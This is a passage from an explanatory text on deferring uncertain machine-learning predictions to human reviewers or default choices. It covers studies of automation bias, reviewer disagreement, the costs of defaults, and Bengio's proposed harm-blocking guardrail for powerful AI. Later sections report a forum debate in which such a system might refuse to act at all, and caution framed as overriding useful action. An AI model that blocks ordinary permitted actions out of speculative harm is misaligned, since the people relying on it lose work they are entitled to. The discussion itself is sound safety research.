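If the reviewer's job is to correct errors, Inoshita and Ueno's choice is better. Mukherjee and colleagues send reviewers the group of texts on which their model is most accurate, so a reviewer would have to be right more than 85.7% of the time to improve on it. These are also texts that people disagree about. The group with the most errors contains texts that a person could read easily. Collecting training data may help future customers, but it doesn't correct the current errors.

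Sending contested cases to a human reviewer makes more sense if the reviewer's job is to take responsibility for the decision. When a borderline joke might break the rules, a platform may want a named person to make and explain the decision, even if the model would match the majority as often as that person does. Reporting the ambiguity instead is an option only where someone can use the report. A program that studies moods can record that a face looks 60% sad, but a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up.

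Mukherjee and colleagues report one result that supports asking people about ambiguous cases. On the restaurant reviews, replacing the most ambiguous concept predictions with the recorded labels raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points for replacing those on which the predictors disagreed most. But this result also assumes a perfect reviewer. Annotators had answered "unknown" for 52% of the concept labels in this collection, so a real reviewer often could not have supplied the correction.

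### How people respond to a deferral

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured how well people do on the cases a system refers to them. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of which are empty because wind or heat set off the camera. An ensemble of models decided whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred when its score fell within a middle range. The researchers gave each of 198 people 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the models were right on exactly half.

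Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph. Individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time in the project's ordinary data, which consist mostly of easier images. Participants who did not see a prediction scored 66.3% where the models were right and 50.5%, no better than guessing, where the models were wrong. The same photographs were hard for both people and models, so assuming that a reviewer is always right would describe these participants very poorly.

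The information shown to participants also affected their accuracy. Telling them that the system had deferred, without giving its prediction, raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the message to mean the photograph was hard and looked more carefully. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy on average. On photographs that the models had misclassified, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Participants were most likely to follow the models when they were least confident in their own answers.

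Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that a deferral message can also do harm. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real hospital records. The condition can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and six with it. In the AI cases, one group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system replaced potentially harmful predictions with a message that it deferred to the clinician. About 11% of the withheld predictions were correct.

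| Setting | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference between 55% and 62% accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. A simulation that combined the AI's predictions with the clinicians' unaided decisions would have used 62% as the accuracy on the deferred conditions.

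Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. They may also have thought more about the diseases for which they could see a prediction. Neither problem could arise for Bondi and colleagues' participants, who answered only one question about each photograph. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that practice might help. But the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was not designed to compare the groups.

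### Showing uncertainty to the person who decides

A system can also give every case to a person and show how uncertain the prediction is. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 445 people who predicted incomes, credit risks and students' results from short descriptions. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy considerably, and seeing its uncertainty as well raised it slightly further. A second experiment, with 600 people, compared single figures, ranges and two styles of chart, and found no difference between them.

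Even when shown the uncertainty information, only 7 of 148 people in the first experiment did better than the AI advising them. Participants had the same information as the AI, so they had little to add. The uncertainty information was also better than a working system could offer, because the researchers used the correct answers to check and tune it.

Two papers from 2026 report less encouraging results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty rated their confidence at 5.78 out of 7 on average, the same as people who received no explanation. They also did not report relying on the AI any more or less. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes earlier work in which displaying confidence did not improve decisions because users struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also describes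 an experiment in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not make people more accurate.

The level of detail at which uncertainty is marked can matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with language models, found that marking the uncertainty of individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often but apparently didn't help them find its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations between parts of an answer led people to follow fewer links and run fewer web searches, seemingly because they used the marks as a substitute for checking.

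### Workload and unflagged errors

The main benefit of referral is that it saves people's time. Bondi and colleagues' system deferred 1% of its photographs, which would leave people about 1,000 to look at each month instead of 109,000. They estimate that this would take no more than about 3 hours, compared with 302. The larger figure assumes ten seconds for every photograph, but they also estimate that an easy one takes only one second, which would reduce the time for reviewing everything to about 33 hours. Referral would then save over 90% of the time, less than the 99% cut in the number of photographs, because the ones that remain are the slow ones. A team should therefore estimate its workload from the time that referred cases take, not the time an average case takes.

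Referral also leaves people with less protection against errors that the system doesn't flag. If the system decides those cases itself, no person sees them. If it shows its predictions to a person, the person may follow them. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 50% when they saw wrong predictions, and a missed flag would expose them to the same risk. The study's deferral system withheld every wrong prediction because the researchers knew the answers. If a system based on the predictive spread caught only 60% of them, accuracy on those decisions would be roughly 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 50% = 53%. It could be lower if clinicians took the absence of a flag as a sign that a prediction was safe.

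A team can mix some unflagged cases into the reviewers' queue, without marking them or showing the system's answer, so that reviewers don't assume every case was difficult for the system. The random check described earlier already requires people to review unflagged cases. But hiding which cases were flagged also removes the deferral message that helped people with the Serengeti photographs, so the team should test both versions with its own reviewers.

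### When reviewers disagree

Giving a case to several reviewers helps if it has a definite answer that most of them can find. The Serengeti project collects at least five volunteer labels for each photograph, continuing until the volunteers reach a consensus. On a test set that experts had also labelled, the volunteers agreed with the experts 96% of the time.

Suppose three reviewers work independently and decide by majority. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. If each guesses between two answers, the majority is right half the time, so the extra reviews add nothing. If each is right 42% of the time, roughly the accuracy of people who saw a wrong prediction for a Serengeti photograph, the majority is right only 38% of the time. Reviewers should answer before they see the system's prediction or one another's answers, because a shared hint can lead several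 of them to the same mistake.

The right response to a split between reviewers depends on its cause. If one of them was careless, another independent review will usually settle the case. If they lack information, they need more context, such as the name of the town beside a smudged postcode. If they understand the rules differently, the team has to clarify the rules, because more votes would only measure how common each interpretation is among its staff. Some cases will still divide careful reviewers who have the same information and follow the same rules. A majority vote can decide these cases, but the record should show the split.

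Those records are also useful as training data. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments on restaurant reviews, a model's ambiguity output had a rank correlation of 0.785 with annotators' uncertainty when it was trained on their individual answers. The correlation was 0.523 when the model estimated ambiguity without those answers, and 0.356 when it had no dedicated ambiguity output. A team that saves each reviewer's answer, and not just the final decision, can use the saved answers to predict which future inputs will divide its reviewers.

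## Falling back on a default choice

Some flagged inputs can't wait for a reviewer. A car's braking system has a fraction of a second to decide whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian. A website that flags 1% of a million daily comments would need about 83 hours of reading a day, at 30 seconds each. And where a mistake costs only a few pence, a review costs more than the mistake it might prevent. In such cases the system needs a default choice, which its designers fix in advance. There are four common kinds:

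- Give no answer. A photo library leaves a doubtful picture without a tag.
- Apply a fixed precautionary label. A screening programme records a doubtful photograph of an eye as diseased.
- Leave things as they are. A heating system keeps its current setting.
- Take a safe action. A robot arm stops moving.

### No default is neutral

A default affects the outcome, though it can look neutral because nobody chose it for the particular case. A comment has to be either visible or hidden, so if a moderation system gives no answer, the result depends on the website's other rules. The doubtful comment will be visible if the site publishes comments at once, but hidden if it holds them for clearance. Stopping is also a default that can do harm, for example when a delivery robot stops on a level crossing.

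Suppose 40 of 100 flagged comments are toxic. The table compares three defaults in a children's chat room, where a visible toxic comment does a lot of damage, and on a news site, where removing a harmless comment is the worse mistake.

| Default | Chat room: cost per toxic / harmless comment | Chat room: total | News site: cost per toxic / harmless comment | News site: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
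| Leave visible | 20 / 0 | 800 | 1 / 0 | 40 |
| Show behind a warning | 8 / 0.5 | 350 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 50 |
| Remove | 0 / 1 | 60 | 0 / 4 | 240 |

Removal is the best default in the chat room and the worst on the news site, for the same 100 comments. In general, removing beats leaving visible when the share of toxic comments among those flagged exceeds

cost of a wrong removal / (cost of a wrong removal + cost of a visible toxic comment)

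which is about 5% in the chat room and 80% on the news site. A compromise can also win. On the news site, the warning costs 50 whatever the mix, so it is the cheapest default if between 50% and 87.5% of the flagged comments are toxic.

A single default for all flagged comments makes sense if their predicted probabilities are unreliable, or if the team does not want to impose a decision that another training run would have reversed. If the team trusted the predictive mean for each comment, it could do better by choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss in each case.

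### Abstaining when the models contradict each other

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied decisions that another training run would reverse. The researchers trained 100 simple classifiers on different random resamples of COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether people will reoffend. All 100 predicted that one person in the test set would reoffend, but they split on another, so that person's prediction depended on which model the developers happened to train.

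They measure this with self-consistency, the chance that two models from the same training process give an input the same class. If B₀ of B models choose one class and B₁ choose the other, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

Unanimous models score 1, and an even split among many models scores about 0.5. The measure uses only the class each model chooses, so it can differ sharply from the predictive spread. Images A and B from the first section had spreads of 0.01 and 0.38. If a probability of 0.5 or more counts as a vote for "7", the models split three to two on both images, and both get a self-consistency of 0.4, the lowest possible with five models. A system that abstains when self-consistency is low would abstain on both images, while one that uses the spread would abstain only on B.

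Self-consistency also depends on how serious each of the two mistakes is, because that determines the cutoff for each vote. If the cutoff for a "7" were 0.6, all five models would classify image A as a "1", and its self-consistency would rise to 1 even though none of the probabilities had changed.

On COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues also trained 101 random forests, which combine many decision trees. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means at least 19 of the 101 forests predicted a different outcome from the majority. For nearly a quarter, the forests were almost evenly split. Cooper and colleagues propose averaging such models and abstaining where self-consistency is low, and report that this improves accuracy. A cutoff of 0.7 would leave about half of these people without a prediction.

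Something still has to happen to people whose cases are flagged. If the default is to leave things as they are, a defendant in custody stays there, and a precautionary label of "will reoffend" may have the same result. A default can also affect some groups more than others. Self-consistency on COMPAS was almost the same across racial groups, but on Old Adult, another standard data set, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

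### Agents that ask a mentor

Disagreement can also decide when a system that acts repeatedly should ask for help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can let a mentor, such as a person, choose an action on its behalf. The agent keeps a posterior over world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. At each step it does the following:

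1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they hold more than a share β of the posterior.
2. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward in the worst of those world-models. This worst-case reward is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
4. It asks the mentor if this figure exceeds the pessimistic value plus a positive random amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

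Suppose four world-models have weights of 60%, 25%, 11% and 4%, and β is 0.95. The first three hold 96%, so the agent ignores the fourth. Suppose one plan would earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in those three worlds, and another would earn 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The agent prefers the second plan because its worst case is 0.4 instead of 0.1. If the sampled mentor would earn 0.7, the agent asks whenever the random amount is below 0.3. That happens 15% of the time if the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest. A danger predicted only by the fourth world-model would have no effect unless β rose to 0.96 or more.

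This agent can act even when its leading world-models disagree. Disagreement tends to lower the worst case, which makes asking the mentor look better by comparison. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of asking falls to zero because all the leading world-models come to predict almost the same things as the true one. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have described that event. The proofs assume that the true world is among the hypotheses, and no computer could run the agent as defined in full generality.

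*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that tries to copy a demonstrator and comes closer to acting only on agreement. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to the demonstrator choosing that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator.

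For example, suppose three hypotheses about a driver give braking probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and accelerating probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The agent takes the lowest probability for each action, so it brakes with probability 0.6, accelerates with probability 0.1 and asks with the remaining 0.3. One accurate hypothesis in the leading group therefore keeps the agent from doing something the driver would almost never do. The paper gives the first finite-time error bounds for an agent in general environments, where earlier results covered only the long run. It also drops the usual assumption that the agent can start again after a mistake.

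Both designs assume that the mentor will answer. A driver who has not been watching the road may need several seconds to take over, and the car needs a default choice for that time.

### Blocking an action that might do harm

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has proposed that much more powerful systems should, by default, not act. In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023), he illustrated this with a robot in front of two doors. Two theories fit everything the robot has seen. Under the first, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. If the theories are equally likely and the robot adopts one at random, there is a 25% chance that it adopts the second while the first is true, and people die. A robot that considers both theories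 goes right, because neither predicts deaths there.

The rule in the talk was to block an action if the posterior probability of harm exceeds a threshold. That probability is a predictive mean, so disagreement between the theories plays no separate part. The written version of February 2024, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, instead searches for a single hypothesis H for which

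P(H, harm | action, context, data) > threshold

The left side is the hypothesis's weight multiplied by the chance of harm if the hypothesis is true. A later paper by Bengio and collaborators, discussed in *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, uses the chance of harm under the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible.

These rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose four plausible theories with weights of 5% each predict certain harm, and the theories holding the other 80% predict none. The average chance of harm is 0.20, the highest value in Bengio's search is 0.05, and the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory is 1. A threshold of 0.1 would block the action under the average and worst-case rules but not under the search. The search needs a lower threshold to be as cautious as the average, because the average is the sum of the values the search compares.

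This method depends on having the right hypotheses. Bengio worries less about including false hypotheses, which only make the system too careful, than about missing a true one. The system can then be confident that a harmful action is safe, and drawing more samples from the same flawed approximation does not reveal the error. He suggests exploring beyond the hypotheses the network already rates as likely, and making sure the candidates include theories from the scientific literature. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he adds that a complete theory of the world would usually be too large for these calculations, so a practical version might need partial explanations.

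### The objections

LessWrong forum users debated the February 2024 proposal in a thread titled *Bengio's alignment proposal towards a cautious scientist AI*. One commenter doubted that it would improve much on an ordinary ensemble, which is already a small sample from the posterior. On this view, a more careful method would help only if the decision depended on hypotheses too rare to appear among a handful of networks. One reply was that a usable posterior would let designers choose, for each context, how much weight a warning needs before the system acts on it. The response was that designers can already set and vary a threshold on the output of an ordinary classifier or ensemble.

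*Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* supports the comparison with an ensemble. It argues that every Bayesian method for large networks is approximate, and that ensembles often come closer to the ideal than methods with "Bayesian" in their name. But Izmailov and colleagues' comparison with carefully drawn samples suggests that an ensemble may estimate the average prediction well enough and still misjudge how much weight the dissenting hypotheses deserve.

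The same discussion raised the possibility that posterior samples hardly differ in practice because one deep network already behaves like an ensemble, as Kirsch also suggested. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* takes the opposite view, citing work that found large connected regions of parameter settings that fit the training data almost equally well but make meaningfully different predictions on new data. Whether the samples differ has to be tested for each system, and the answer can vary from input to input. If they hardly differ, five samples estimate the average almost as well as 500, which helps the case for ensembles, but disagreement would rarely flag an input.

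The most serious objection is that the system may never do anything if any low-weight hypothesis of harm can block an action. For example, a commenter described a hypothesis that predicts harm whenever people would not understand what is going on. The data can't rule it out because it fits every past case that people understood, and it would block exactly the new actions for which a powerful system might be useful.

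One response from defenders was to read the proposal less literally, so that the AI would estimate an action's expected harm and pause or refer the action to people if the estimate was too high. Another was to accept some paralysis. One commenter argued that an AI that can't be put in charge of a burning aeroplane could still invent useful technology and help design safer successors. The commenter thought the real danger was that programmers would gradually reduce the AI's caution until it became useful. Cohen and Hutter mention a related experimental result from 2003, in which extreme pessimism did a learning agent more harm than good.

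Inaction can itself be harmful. The example in another comment was a runaway trolley that the AI could divert. Comparing the world with and without the intervention does not fully solve this, because a system that needs strong evidence before it acts will still lean towards doing nothing. One reply was that people also blame themselves more for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and that early AI systems might be easier to control if they did the same. The critic mostly agreed but thought this could go wrong once AI already ran many things, because stopping would then be a much larger intervention.

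According to several comments, the main difficulty is determining whether a hypothesis implies harm at all. A sampled digit classifier directly outputs a probability for "7", but a model of the world has no such output for "harm". Bengio's partial answer is to treat the meaning of harm as uncertain too and consider every plausible interpretation of it.

### The chance of missing a rare hypothesis

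Part of this dispute comes down to arithmetic. If a hypothesis has posterior weight w, the chance that it appears at least once in S independent samples is

1 − (1 − w)^S

| Posterior weight | In 5 samples | In 20 samples | In 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

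A commenter on the forum estimated that an ensemble of N models can catch hypotheses with a weight as low as about 1/N. That is somewhat generous, because 100 samples still miss a hypothesis with a weight of 1% more than a third of the time. For large N, a hypothesis needs a weight of about 3/N to have a 95% chance of being sampled. With five models it needs a weight of 45%, so if all five predict no harm, hypotheses of harm could still hold nearly half the posterior.

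Missing an unlikely hypothesis matters more when the stakes are higher. A moderation system can usually tolerate missing a 1% chance that a comment is toxic. But an action with a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 1,000 is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 0.1%, and five samples aren't enough to establish that.

If a single warning is enough to block an action, sampling more models also blocks more harmless actions. Suppose each model wrongly predicts harm for 0.1% of harmless actions, independently of the others. Five models would block about 0.5% of harmless actions, 100 would block about 10%, and 2,995 would block about 95%. Real models' mistakes overlap, so the figures would be lower in practice, but they would still rise with the number of models.

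Requiring more warnings helps only with hypotheses that are not too rare. Suppose an action is blocked only if at least 30 of 3,000 samples predict harm. False alarms average three per action, so they would almost never block one. A true hypothesis with a weight of 2% would produce about 60 warnings and almost always block the action, but one with a weight of 0.1% would add only about three, which is too few. This supports the sceptics on very rare hypotheses. When a hypothesis has a weight of a few percent, however, hundreds of samples can reliably detect the harm it predicts, while an ensemble of five can't.

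Bengio has since described a design that avoids counting samples. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he proposed training one network, the "predictor", with an objective whose best possible solution is the Bayesian answer. If the training succeeded, a hypothesis under which harm is certain, with a weight of 1%, would add one percentage point to the predicted chance of harm, whereas sampling could miss that hypothesis. The network would return only the predictive mean, so measuring how far the hypotheses disagreed would require a separate estimate.

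### Default, review or both

A default takes effect at once and with almost no effort, while a review is slower and takes someone's time but can correct the individual case. A named reviewer can also explain the decision. When a default is applied, nobody has looked at the particular case, so the people who chose the default have to answer for the outcome. They can do that only if the records show which outcomes were defaults. If a screening programme records a doubtful eye as "diseased" without noting that the classifier abstained, a doctor may later mistake the label for a finding.

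The system also learns more from a reviewer than from a default, because a reviewer's answer is a new label, while a default often hides the correct answer. A site that removes a comment won't find out whether readers would have objected to it, and a bank that refuses a loan won't learn whether the customer would have repaid it. Cohen and Hutter's agent has the same limitation because it updates its beliefs about the mentor only at the steps where it asked. On its own, a pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it might never find out that an action it avoids is safe. A team that relies on a default should therefore still send a random share of the defaulted cases to reviewers.

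When a late answer is still useful, a system can apply the default immediately and queue the case for review. In the chat room, permanently removing all 100 flagged comments cost 60. Suppose the site hides them instead, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes checks each one at a cost of 0.3, or 30 in total. If each of the 60 harmless comments costs 0.02 for every hour it stays hidden, the delay costs 1.2 an hour. Hiding and reviewing the comments then costs less than permanent removal if the wait is under 25 hours.

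Falling back on a default choice works only if the choice can be reversed. An email filter can quarantine a doubtful message, but it should not delete it. The timing of the harm also matters. If a toxic comment does most of its damage in the first hour and stays visible until a reviewer sees it the next day, even the right decision will prevent very little of the harm.

The order of the queue should reflect the harm done by waiting as well as the benefit of a review. A case whose default does no harm for a week can wait behind one whose default does harm every hour. The team also has to decide what happens to cases that nobody reaches. It can set a time limit, after which the provisional outcome either becomes final or goes to someone with the authority to bring in more reviewers. If there is no limit, a growing backlog makes the default permanent without anyone deciding that it should be.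 Reviewers should also be told that the provisional outcome is a placeholder, or see the case without it, because they might otherwise read it as evidence, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study may have done with withheld predictions.
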